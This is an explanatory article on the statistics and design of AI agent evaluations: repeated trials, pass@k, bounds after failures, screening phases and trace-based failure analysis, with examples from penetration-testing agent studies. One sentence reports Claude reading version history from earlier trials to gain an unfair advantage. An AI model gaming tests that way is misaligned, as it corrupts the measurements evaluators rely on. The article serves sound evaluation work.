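# Testing AI agents with a screening phase and repeated trials, and what changes when one success is enough

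## Why one run of an agent is not enough

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or hits a limit. Companies and researchers test agents to learn which tasks they can do, from repairing software to breaking into a computer system. They give the agent a task and check the outcome. The same agent often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. Evaluators therefore repeat runs. Because runs cost money, some first try everything cheaply, then spend most of their budget on whatever looked promising.

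### Trials and how evaluators score them

The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model instructions and tools and passes results back to it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a benchmark's tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another. A result therefore applies to a *configuration*, meaning one fixed combination of model, harness, prompt, tools and budget, tried on one task. A *trial* is one complete run of a configuration from a freshly reset environment.

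A run's budget is easy to overlook. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests models on cyberattack challenges, describes a run as a series of steps that ends when the model solves the challenge or reaches a set limit. It stopped runs at 100 steps on one challenge and 1,000 on another. An agent that fails within 100 steps might succeed within 1,000, so changing the limit creates a new configuration.

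A program usually decides whether a trial succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check the database for the reservation. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, grades a repair by running the project's own tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, compares the final database with the expected one and passes the agent only if it made every required change and no wrong ones.

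That benchmark also counts system errors as failures. The rule is sensible, but it means that some recorded failures have nothing to do with the agent. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, as many as 6% of tasks in its early runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, failed because of errors in the infrastructure hosting the trial.

### Why identical trials differ

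A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens; at temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs repeatable in practice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests a server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, two set-ups differed only in what followed a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have matched. Yet at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks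 (11.5%) passed on the first attempt in one set-up and failed in the other. Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for some current models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any non-default sampling setting, according to *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026).

The environment also makes results vary. A web service can respond slowly, or a brief spike in memory use can make the host kill the container. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though it has not measured the effect. People who use a provider's model over a network have even less control. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one machine-learning task hundreds of times with fixed agent versions and model names, but could not know which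 build of a model the provider was serving on a given day.

Small differences then grow, because everything the model writes becomes part of its later input. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, that had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run planned to search for the class and the other planned to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the task. Such early splits were typical. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median split came at token 5 with the recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0, so temperature 0 delayed the split but didn't prevent it.

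An early mistake can do more damage in a longer task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office workflows, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on a task about a personnel grievance. One run completed the stage in the first application and then stalled, while another earned no points. Results in the benchmark varied most on complex tasks that span several applications.

### What trials estimate

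A configuration's *per-trial success probability*, p, is the chance that a single trial succeeds. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from repeated trials. If 22 of 100 trials succeed, the estimate is 22%. A single trial can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%, and a configuration with p = 0.3 will fail that trial 70% of the time. For a rarer ability, with p = 0.01, the first success takes 100 trials on average.

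All of this assumes that trials are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. The main safeguard is resetting the environment between trials. In some internal tests, Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Shared faults can instead lower the scores. If one memory shortage makes ten trials fail together, the evaluator learns about that shortage but very little about the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly states that the usual formulas hold when earlier attempts leave nothing changed for later ones.

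Evaluators summarize trials with three rates. The *mean success rate*, or pass@1, is the share of trials that succeed, which for one configuration is p. The *at-least-once rate*, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. All k trials fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the at-least-once rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The *every-time rate*, or pass^k, is the chance that all k trials succeed, which is p^k.

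With p = 0.3 and ten trials, the mean is 30%, the at-least-once rate 97% and the every-time rate about 0.0006%. The gaps depend heavily on p:

| p | Mean success rate | At least once in 10 trials | Every time in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | practically 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |

The mean rate measures typical performance, which is what a person can expect from asking once. The at-least-once rate measures what a user can get by trying repeatedly, if there is a way to tell which attempt worked, such as a set of software tests. It also applies to an attacker who can keep trying and needs to get in only once. The every-time rate matters to people who must depend on the agent. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations for shops and airlines, introduced it because a shop wants every customer's request handled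 correctly and has little use for an agent that succeeds only on some attempts.

These formulas describe one configuration, but a benchmark averages over many tasks with different values of p. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to mean success rates because they don't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often at random. Suppose two agents both average 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has p = 0.5 on every task. Over ten trials, the first has an at-least-once rate of 50% and the second 99.9%.

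### How far scores move in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest direct test of this variation among the studies named here. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. Each pass through the 500 tasks yields one score, the kind that papers and leaderboards usually report.

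Each set-up's best and worst scores out of ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness averaged 31.4%, with single passes ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Temperature 0, which an evaluator might choose to make results more repeatable, never reduced the standard deviation, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the simpler harness to 20.4%.

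A two-point gain reported from a single pass could therefore easily be luck. The authors calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about nine passes per agent at the median level of noise, and a one-point gain takes 36. Repetition also changed the picture of what the agents could do. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview had a mean of 34.4%, but it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five trials and only 15.5% all five times. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once. It evidently had little or no chance on many tasks and was nearly certain to solve others.

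Total scores over hundreds of tasks also look steadier than the results on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on elements of web pages, ran GPT-5 mini twice and got 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a review of coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times, and the overall quality index barely changed. Yet of the 32 test scenarios, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

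Bjarnason's models were well short of the frontier, and the evidence on whether better models have the same problem is mixed. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 three attempts each at 20 problems. Astra's outcome changed between attempts on eight problems and Fable's on seven, though some of this variation may have come from the random noise in the problems, which also changed between attempts. But *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran Astra five times on 50 desktop-computer tasks and found almost no variation. Its mean success rate was 87.2%, and it succeeded at least once in five trials on 88.0% of tasks. Instability seems to depend more on the match between agent and task than on the agent alone. It is greatest where p is near one half and vanishes where the agent nearly always or nearly never succeeds. The five trials showed that one run would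 have been enough for those desktop tasks.

### Why evaluators split the work into two phases

Repeating every run is expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified at $715 to $935 for three recent frontier models, and one pass through a related benchmark with images at up to $2,270. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Doing each of those runs eight times would cost roughly $320,000, as *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates. The same article reports that dropping tasks can cut the cost of fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

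A two-phase design saves money by giving some configurations more trials than others. In the *screening phase*, evaluators give every configuration a few trials, or cheap ones, and use the results to decide which to keep. In the *repeated-trial phase*, they run the remaining configurations many more times, enough to estimate p with some precision. With 200 configurations, 50 trials of each would take 10,000 trials. Screening with three trials each, keeping 40 configurations and running 50 trials of those takes 2,600. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a similar design. They began with six agents on six model services at three runs per pairing, then took the three agents with the best averages on one provider's models and ran each of them 52 times on each of two models. Among the six pairings in the second phase, comparing three runs of one pairing with three of another put the weaker one ahead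 28% to 44% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, used pilot runs only to find versions that did not work. The version with the best pilot result, 7 of 15 tasks, succeeded in fewer runs than the baseline agent in the next round.

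## Telling a failure that always recurs from a capability that shows only sometimes

A configuration that fails all three of its screening trials may have a *deterministic failure*, meaning that the agent cannot succeed on any trial, for example because the server it has to reach is down or the task needs a tool it doesn't have. Its probability of success on each trial, p, is then zero, so more trials won't help. Or the agent may have an *intermittent capability*, meaning that it succeeds on some trials and fails on others with nothing changed between them. An agent with p = 0.1 fails all three screening trials 73% of the time, and its first success may come only after many trials.

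One genuine success is enough to show that p, the agent's probability of success on a trial, is above zero. Repeated failures can't prove that p is zero, because they are always compatible with some small positive value. They can only lower the largest value of p that remains plausible.

### What a run of failures rules out

Recall that n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.5, five straight failures would happen only 3% of the time, so anyone who sees them can reasonably stop believing in p = 0.5. With p = 0.1 they would happen 59% of the time, which makes them weak evidence against it. The usual cut-off is 5%. The largest believable p is the one at which n failures would have exactly that probability:

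(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% upper bound. The 95% means that an evaluator who applies the method to many configurations will set the bound below the true p at most 5% of the time. For a particular configuration, the probability that p lies below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high p was before the trials.

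| Trials, all failures | Upper bound on p | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The approximation 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The exact bound is therefore about 1 − e^(−3/n), which is close to 3/n when 3/n is small. The shortcut always overestimates the bound. The error is half a percentage point or less from about 30 trials, but it is 15 points at five trials, and at three the shortcut gives a bound of 100%, which rules out nothing.

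These bounds are loose at the sample sizes evaluators can usually manage. Five failures in five trials are compatible with an agent that succeeds almost half the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 straight failures by a single configuration on a single task.

### Tasks that no run has solved

Most benchmarks include many tasks that an agent has never solved, but some of these may still be within its ability. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the baseline agent, built on Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model, attempted each of 128 repair tasks eight times. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. For any one of those 83 tasks, eight failures put the 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate at 31%. An agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

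Two modified versions of the agent, each tested alongside the baseline, attempted each of the same 83 tasks four times. Together they solved seven of the tasks, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. The study doesn't credit the modifications with making these tasks solvable, because the unchanged agent would also produce a few successes in eight more runs per task if its p on those tasks were low rather than zero.

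The same counts do show that the agent's chance of success is below one in ten on most of the 83 tasks. If p had been 0.1 on all of them, the 664 runs should have produced about 66 successes, and about 47 of the tasks should have been solved at least once. This assumes that the modified agents were roughly as good as the original. Pooling the tasks narrows the range of plausible success rates for the group, but it doesn't show which of the remaining 76 tasks are impossible for the agent and which need a hundred tries.

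With fewer runs per task, the tasks that fail every time are more likely to include some that the agent can sometimes do. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed runs of 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs that had three runs, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time and 515 had mixed results. Intermittent capability is therefore common, appearing in 22.5% of pairs after only three runs.

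Some of the 1,485 pairings that failed all three runs must also be intermittent, since three failures only put an upper bound of 63% on p, the chance of success per run. How many depends on p, and three runs per pairing are too few to show whether it is closer to 1/3 or 0.1. Of the 515 pairings with mixed results, 267 succeeded exactly once. If pairings like these have p = 1/3, two will fail all three runs for every three that succeed once, so about 180 of the constant failures would really be intermittent. If they have p = 0.1, three will fail every time for each one that succeeds once, and the figure rises to about 800.

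The bound also assumes that trials are independent, and a large set of trials may contain only a few independent ones. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent jobs on simulated web services. Each model tried each chain five times, for 95 trials per chain, and on 18 of the 226 chains every trial failed. If those 95 trials were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3%. But five tries by one model share that model's blind spots, so Wan and colleagues counted each model once and bounded the probability that a model passes a chain at least once in five tries. With no passes from 19 models, that bound is 14.6%. Related models share blind spots too, and the 19 came from only about seven separate training pipelines. Counting each pipeline once raises the bound to 34.8%.

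### Finding the cause in the trace

Counting outcomes can't distinguish a success probability, p, of zero from one just above zero, but the trace of a failed trial can help. The *trace* is the record of what the model wrote, the actions it took and their results, together with the logs of the surrounding software. If the trace shows an obstacle that no available action could get past, p is zero and a few trials are enough. If the agent could have succeeded with one better decision, p is probably above zero and more trials are worth running.

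Sorting failures by cause also shows what would have to change before a success became possible:

| Cause of failure | Typical evidence in the trace | Could another trial succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | A required service never starts, or the grader rejects a correct solution | Only after a repair |
| Provider error | The model's server returns an error or a usage limit | Yes, once the service recovers |
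| Refusal | The model, or a filter in front of it, declines the request | Sometimes; a different prompt or approved access may be necessary |
| Exhausted budget | The run stops while the agent is still making progress | Perhaps; more likely with a larger budget |
| Fixed obstacle in the interface | A necessary action is unavailable or has no effect, every time | No, until the interface changes |
| Wrong reasoning | The agent had what it needed and made a poor choice | Often |

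The clearest deterministic failures come from interfaces. Li (2026), in *PreAct*, tested agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. Three phone tasks and one desktop task failed on all five random seeds, with both underlying models and in every setting tried. Li traced the phone failures to the interface. One task required drawing on a canvas that was missing from the accessibility tree, the structured description of the screen that software can read. Another required a brightness slider that didn't respond to scrolling. In the third, the status bar showed an out-of-date Wi-Fi icon. Five failures alone would have left an upper bound of 45% on p, the success rate. Knowing that the slider doesn't respond to scrolling is a much better reason to believe that p is zero.

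Changing one part of a configuration can confirm a suspected cause. When Li raised the step limit from between 20 and 30 to 60, the average rose from 9.8 to 11.6 completed tasks out of 15, so some of the failures had come from having too few steps. On the brightness task, the agent used up the extra steps and still failed.

How runs end can show whether a larger budget is worth trying. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* recorded 3,212 failed runs of agents built on the small Gemma model. In 93% of them the agent submitted a repair that failed the tests, and only 0.4% ran out of time, so more time would have helped almost none of them. For agents built on a larger Gemma model, the time limit ended 12.6% of runs on one set of tasks, so it is a plausible cause of failure there.

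A broken environment is harder to spot, because the agent's behavior may look like incompetence. Evaluators can guard against it by running a known solution through the grader. For every repair task, the Gemma study checked that the reference repair passed and that an empty one failed. The study dropped one of the 580 tasks because it passed with no repair. This check covers only the grader, so it would miss, for example, a wrong Python version in the agent's command line.

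A task can be solvable and still be unfair. For each of the 18 chains that no model passed, Wan and colleagues had a reference solution that satisfied the grader. But the grader also checked intermediate steps that the agent's shortened instructions didn't mention. The models may have failed because of these missing requirements or because the chains were too hard, and Wan and colleagues leave the cause open. A missing requirement doesn't always reduce p to zero. Another chain had the same defect, but one of its 95 trials passed, which can happen when an agent performs the unmentioned step anyway.

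Wrong reasoning is the cause of failure most likely to hide an intermittent capability. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman et al., 2026) studied two versions of PentestGPT, a system that uses language models to look for ways into a computer. The older version, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, failed both of its trials on a practice machine named Tr0ll. Two failures only bound the success rate below 78%, so the count is nearly worthless. The transcripts were more useful. Before reading them, Lovelace and colleagues drew up a checklist of 14 steps from published solutions. They credited a step only when they found direct evidence of it, such as command output. The two trials completed nine and seven steps.

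In the trial that got further, the agent found a file whose name was the password it needed. It instead tried the file's contents, which were a decoy, and then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. Nothing in the machine prevented it from getting further, so another trial might well go differently, although two transcripts are too few to estimate how often.

Lovelace and colleagues sort such mistakes further. An agent may forget an earlier result, misread a command's output, invent a finding, write a command that can't run, fail to work out a next step from what it knows, or keep varying a tactic that isn't working. They call the last mistake fixation, and it appeared in all three failed transcripts they reviewed.

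Intermittent failures don't always contain a single identifiable mistake. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, and measured how closely each run kept to the tools that most of the successful runs used. The failed runs strayed further, but the gap was not detectable in the first half of the run. After an agent used an unusual tool, its next choice was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that gradual drift causes the failures. But because the gap appears late, the cause could also run the other way, since an agent may use unusual tools because it is already in trouble.

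A test harness can record server errors as model refusals, so it matters which record of a run is trusted. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a server with three deliberate weaknesses. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had refused 42% of the time, but the full logs contained no such refusals. Anthropic's servers had been overloaded, and the harness had treated errors from 91 model calls as refusals. After the second step of a run, a supposed refusal ended the run immediately.

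The other models in Erdem's study failed in different ways. Alibaba's qwen2.5-coder declared the attack finished too early in 52 runs, typically after breaking into one or two of the three services. GPT-4o-mini reached the 25-step limit in 23 runs. A higher limit might turn some of those failures into successes, but it wouldn't help an agent that stops early.

### Which trials to count

It seems wrong to count a trial as the agent's failure if it failed because a server crashed. Lovelace and colleagues admit a trial only if the target worked as intended and the run ended because of the agent's own behavior. They exclude trials in which a service didn't start, the network broke or the harness crashed. They also exclude trials ended by provider usage limits, refusals on policy grounds, or budgets that ran out while the agent was still making progress.

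These rules suit a study of how well an agent reasons. Someone deciding whether to rely on a product would want crashes and refusals counted, because users will meet them too. The business benchmark described earlier takes that approach and scores system errors as failures. Refusals are the most awkward case, because they should count when estimating what a criminal could do with the model as sold, but they obscure what it could do for someone who had got past its safeguards.

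When a configuration has no successes, counting invalid trials as failures makes the agent look less capable than the evidence warrants. Ten failures give an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. If four of them were provider errors, only six trials tested the agent, and the bound should be 39%.

When some runs succeed, excluding the runs that errors cut short can raise the success rate. In Erdem's study, Claude Sonnet 4 broke into all three services in 61 of 100 runs, and provider errors cut short the other 39. Its success rate is 61% if those 39 runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Excluding them biases the rate unless errors strike runs at random, and a run that makes more calls has more chances to meet an error. If each call had an independent 8% chance of failing, 43% of 10-call runs would finish without an error, compared with 19% of 20-call runs. The real errors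 came in a burst, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The remaining runs would be disproportionately short, and short runs are often the successful ones. For example, the small Gemma agents took 45 seconds on average when they solved a task and 84 when they didn't.

Excluding runs that hit a budget limit has the same effect, but more directly. Suppose three of ten trials succeed, two get stuck, and five reach the step limit while still working. The success rate is 30% if all ten count and 60% if the five unfinished runs are left out. Using the higher figure means assuming that those five would have succeeded as often as the other five, but slow runs probably wouldn't. If the limit is part of the configuration, it is simplest to count the unfinished runs as failures, because the configuration did fail on them.

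A rule about progress also requires a judgment from someone who knows how the run ended. Lovelace and colleagues define a lack of progress as producing no new finding and trying no meaningfully different approach, and they acknowledge that such calls are partly subjective. In their exploratory runs, three trials of the newer PentestGPT on a harder machine used all 60 allowed decisions without breaking in. The agent kept returning to the same two services, yet each time it had a new objective and followed new evidence. Lovelace and colleagues describe these runs as stalled, but a reader could argue that they were still progressing and should be excluded.

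Excluding runs can also skew the mix of tasks. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a safety filter blocked 87.8% of one model's runs, and the model passed 90.9% of the rest, or about 11% of all its runs. The 90.9% would be comparable with other models' scores only if the filter had blocked runs regardless of the task, so Wan and colleagues left the model out of their ranking. A filter that triggers only once an attack is going well would bias the success rate downward by removing the runs most likely to succeed.

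People are also more likely to look for faults in a failure than in a success. If evaluators check only the logs of failed trials, they will exclude trials where a fault hindered the agent but keep trials where a fault helped it. It is safest to set the exclusion rule before the first trial, apply it to every log, and base it on evidence other than the result. Once the fault has passed, rerunning an affected trial is better than dropping it. Rerunning it during the same outage would again favor short runs.

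Reruns need reporting too. Erdem's software deleted any run in which every call failed and retried it up to three times, but kept runs that failed partway. The published runs therefore include partial provider failures but not total ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* handled interruptions more openly in an experiment of 4,620 runs. It reran each of 24 interrupted jobs once, then repeated the analysis with those jobs scored as failures and reached the same conclusion.

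### Why a failure belongs to a configuration

When a failure is deterministic, the trials support a claim about one configuration, not the broader claim that the model can't set the brightness or can't complete the attack. Any part of that configuration may be the reason that p is zero. An agent that worked from the pixels on the screen might have no trouble with Li's missing canvas, and one with a different gesture might move the slider.

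Lovelace and colleagues found two such obstacles in their own software. The harness rejected any task description that mentioned a forbidden action, even if the description told the agent to avoid it. The part of the agent that carries out commands also had a tool for looking up earlier notes. In one trial with a tight turn limit, it spent so many turns on lookups that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine. They fixed the rule and removed the lookup tool from that part of the agent, without changing the model.

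Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The server in Erdem's study held a file of login details that an agent could find through one service and try on another. The qwen model did so in 57% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did in 100 runs each. The upper bound on their success rates is therefore 3% each, low enough to look like a missing ability. But the harness showed Claude and Gemini only about the last five exchanges of a run, while qwen saw the whole run. GPT-4o-mini saw equally little history but took more steps. Claude or Gemini might reuse the login details if they could still see them, so Erdem declines to attribute the difference to the models.

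Telling the two apart requires changing one thing and rerunning the trials with both the old and new configurations. If an agent succeeds once with a new prompt on a task it failed eight times with the old one, the new prompt may have removed an obstacle, or the agent may have had a 0.1 chance of success on each trial all along.

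## Designing the screening phase

In the screening phase, evaluators run a few trials of every configuration and drop those that look hopeless. They rarely return to a dropped configuration, so they can miss an agent's intermittent capability if three trials happen to fail. This risk depends on the number of screening trials and the rule for advancing, and evaluators can estimate it before they run any trials.

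### Setting up the screen

Evaluators start by listing every configuration they intend to test, with a separate entry for each pairing of agent and model. It is risky to shorten the list by comparing all the agents on one model and then trying other models only with the best agent. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's results, the ranking of agents reversed from one model to another, and switching to a newer model helped one agent more than twice as much as it helped the rest.

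The list should also describe what the model receives. In an early set-up of *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the model's name on the local server contained "gemma4", which made the agent framework label tool results differently from the official scoring system. This caused no crash and no obvious change in the scores. The agent solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two local runs, and 4 in each of two runs on the official type of machine. Only a comparison of the exact text sent to the model revealed the mismatch. A later experiment of 4,620 runs detected no effect of this mismatch or three others on the success rate, but it couldn't rule out a loss of about five percentage points.

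Before any agent runs, the evaluators use the known solution and the empty one described earlier to check that each task can be solved. Otherwise, a task with a broken grader would make every configuration fail the screen. In the Gemma study, the evaluators repeated these checks whenever they changed machines or updated the test software. They ran 1,016 combinations of task and check in more than one place, and each gave the same result every time.

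Each configuration then gets the same number of trials, *s*. A low step limit makes these trials use less compute, but it can hide the capability that the screen is meant to detect. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit on agents' computing power changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

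Evaluators should fix the rule for advancing before they see any results. The Gemma study simulated tests of a modified agent that was no better than the original. Under the rule used in the study's final tests, this agent passed less than 2% of the time. When the simulated evaluators could discard the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, it passed 32% of the time on the smaller set of tasks and 41% on the larger one.

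The last step is to record every dropped configuration, with its settings, its trials and the reason for dropping it. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on more efficient ways to evaluate language models. They warn that when early results determine what to test next, different models go through different tests, so nobody can reproduce the evaluation without complete logs.

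### The chance that a capable configuration survives

Suppose that one success in the screen is enough to advance. A configuration is dropped only if all s trials fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^s if the trials are independent. Its chance of surviving is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^s

This is the at-least-once rate from earlier, with s in place of k. Solving for s gives the number of trials needed for a chosen chance of survival. For a 95% chance, s must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

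| p | Survives 1 trial | Survives 3 trials | Survives 10 trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 66% | 97% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 94% | 99.99% | 4 |

The number of screening trials, s, depends on the smallest success rate, p, worth finding. Three trials are enough if only agents that usually succeed matter, but they will miss most agents that succeed one time in ten.

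As with benchmark averages, the formula overestimates how much of a group will pass screening when evaluators apply it to the group's average p. Suppose the average is 0.1 because half the group has p = 0.2 and the other half has p = 0. Ten trials will keep 45% of the group, but the formula predicts 65%. Real results also vary like this. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* describes a test of 50 language models, each run ten times on 50 known software flaws. Even though the test's designers chose flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, the results varied more than a fixed chance of success would predict.

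### An example with 100 configurations

Suppose an evaluator has 100 configurations. Sixty have no chance of success, 30 are weak, with a success probability of p = 0.1 per trial, and 10 are strong, with p = 0.6. The evaluator doesn't know which are which. Every configuration that succeeds at least once in the screening phase advances to 10 more trials.

With one screening trial each, about three weak and six strong configurations advance. Retesting each of those nine ten times brings the total to 190 trials, and about eight of the nine succeed again. Running ten trials on each of the 100 configurations takes 1,000 trials and finds 29.5 of the 40 capable ones on average. The table gives averages for screens of different sizes.

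| Screening trials each | Weak ones kept (of 30) | Strong ones kept (of 10) | Succeed again in ten retests | Trials in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 190 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 475 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 722 |
| 10, with no retests | 19.5 | 10.0 | – | 1,000 |

A single-trial screen takes few runs, but it drops four of the ten strong configurations, each of which works more often than not. A three-trial screen recovers almost all of those four but still drops 22 of the 30 weak configurations. An evaluator looking for a dependable agent would probably choose three trials. An evaluator who needs to know whether any configuration can break into a server, even occasionally, would be better off running ten trials of every configuration.

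One genuine success in the screen is enough for a configuration to count as capable, even if its retests fail, so the single-trial screen has found nine capable configurations. The retests are for estimating p and exposing successes that came from a faulty grader.

In the three-trial screen, stopping each configuration at its first success would remove only about 23 of the 300 trials, because most configurations never succeed and so use all three.

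### Choosing who advances

Requiring a full success keeps the second phase small, but it often eliminates configurations that succeed rarely. Evaluators can instead advance any configuration that reaches an intermediate *milestone*, such as finding a password or locating the faulty file. An agent with p = 0.1 might reach the milestone in half of its trials, which raises its chance of advancing after three trials from 27% to 87.5%. The most lenient rule advances every configuration unless evaluators can prove from the trace that a fixed obstacle rules out success.

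With a few more assumptions, the example can show the trade-off. Suppose 40 of the 60 hopeless configurations face a fixed obstacle that is visible in the trace and keeps them from reaching the milestone. The other 20 reach the milestone half the time but never get further. The weak configurations also reach it half the time, and the strong ones reach it 90% of the time.

| Rule for advancing | Screening trials each | Configurations advanced | Capable ones that succeed in ten retests | Trials in all |
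|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 3 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 475 |
| Milestone reached | 3 | 53.7 | 27.1 | 837 |
| No proven obstacle | 1 | 60 | 29.5 | 700 |

The milestone rule nearly doubles the number of capable configurations found, but about a third of those it advances are hopeless. Dropping only configurations with a proven obstacle does even better here, because one trial is enough to reveal an obstacle. However, somebody has to read 100 traces, and the result depends on how many obstacles they can prove. If they can prove only ten of the 40, 90 configurations advance and the total reaches 1,000 trials, so the screen saves none.

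Some evaluators rank the configurations and keep only the best. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* did this in three attempts to improve its agent, running each modified version twice on the same 48 tasks. The original agent had never solved 34 of those tasks in six runs, so the comparison depended almost entirely on the other 14. From the spread between runs, the study estimated that the difference in score between two equally good versions would have a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. The best versions from the three attempts scored 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points higher than the original.

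Ranking the versions reliably would have taken about nine times as many runs, or about 830 per version, which is more than the study used in its final tests. The study concluded that a screen of this size should be used mainly to catch versions that don't work. According to the study, AI agents ran the experiments and wrote the text, but the result of every run is public and the calculation is simple. Ling and colleagues also found, more generally, that telling closely matched models apart may take almost the full benchmark.

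### Scoring partial progress

Milestones can also give a numerical estimate of p. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for tasks that an agent solves too rarely to measure directly. They split a task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order, then measured each one separately. For each measurement they started the agent as if it had already passed the earlier milestones, using a solution written by a person. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the separate success rates:

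p ≈ P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given the one before)

If an agent passes each of three milestones 20% of the time, its estimated rate of full success is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A first full success would take 125 trials on average. Twenty trials at each milestone would produce about four successes per milestone, enough for a rough estimate.

The method assumes there is only one route through the task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested that assumption in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using ten tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. They started later milestones from runs that had passed the earlier ones, rather than from a human solution.

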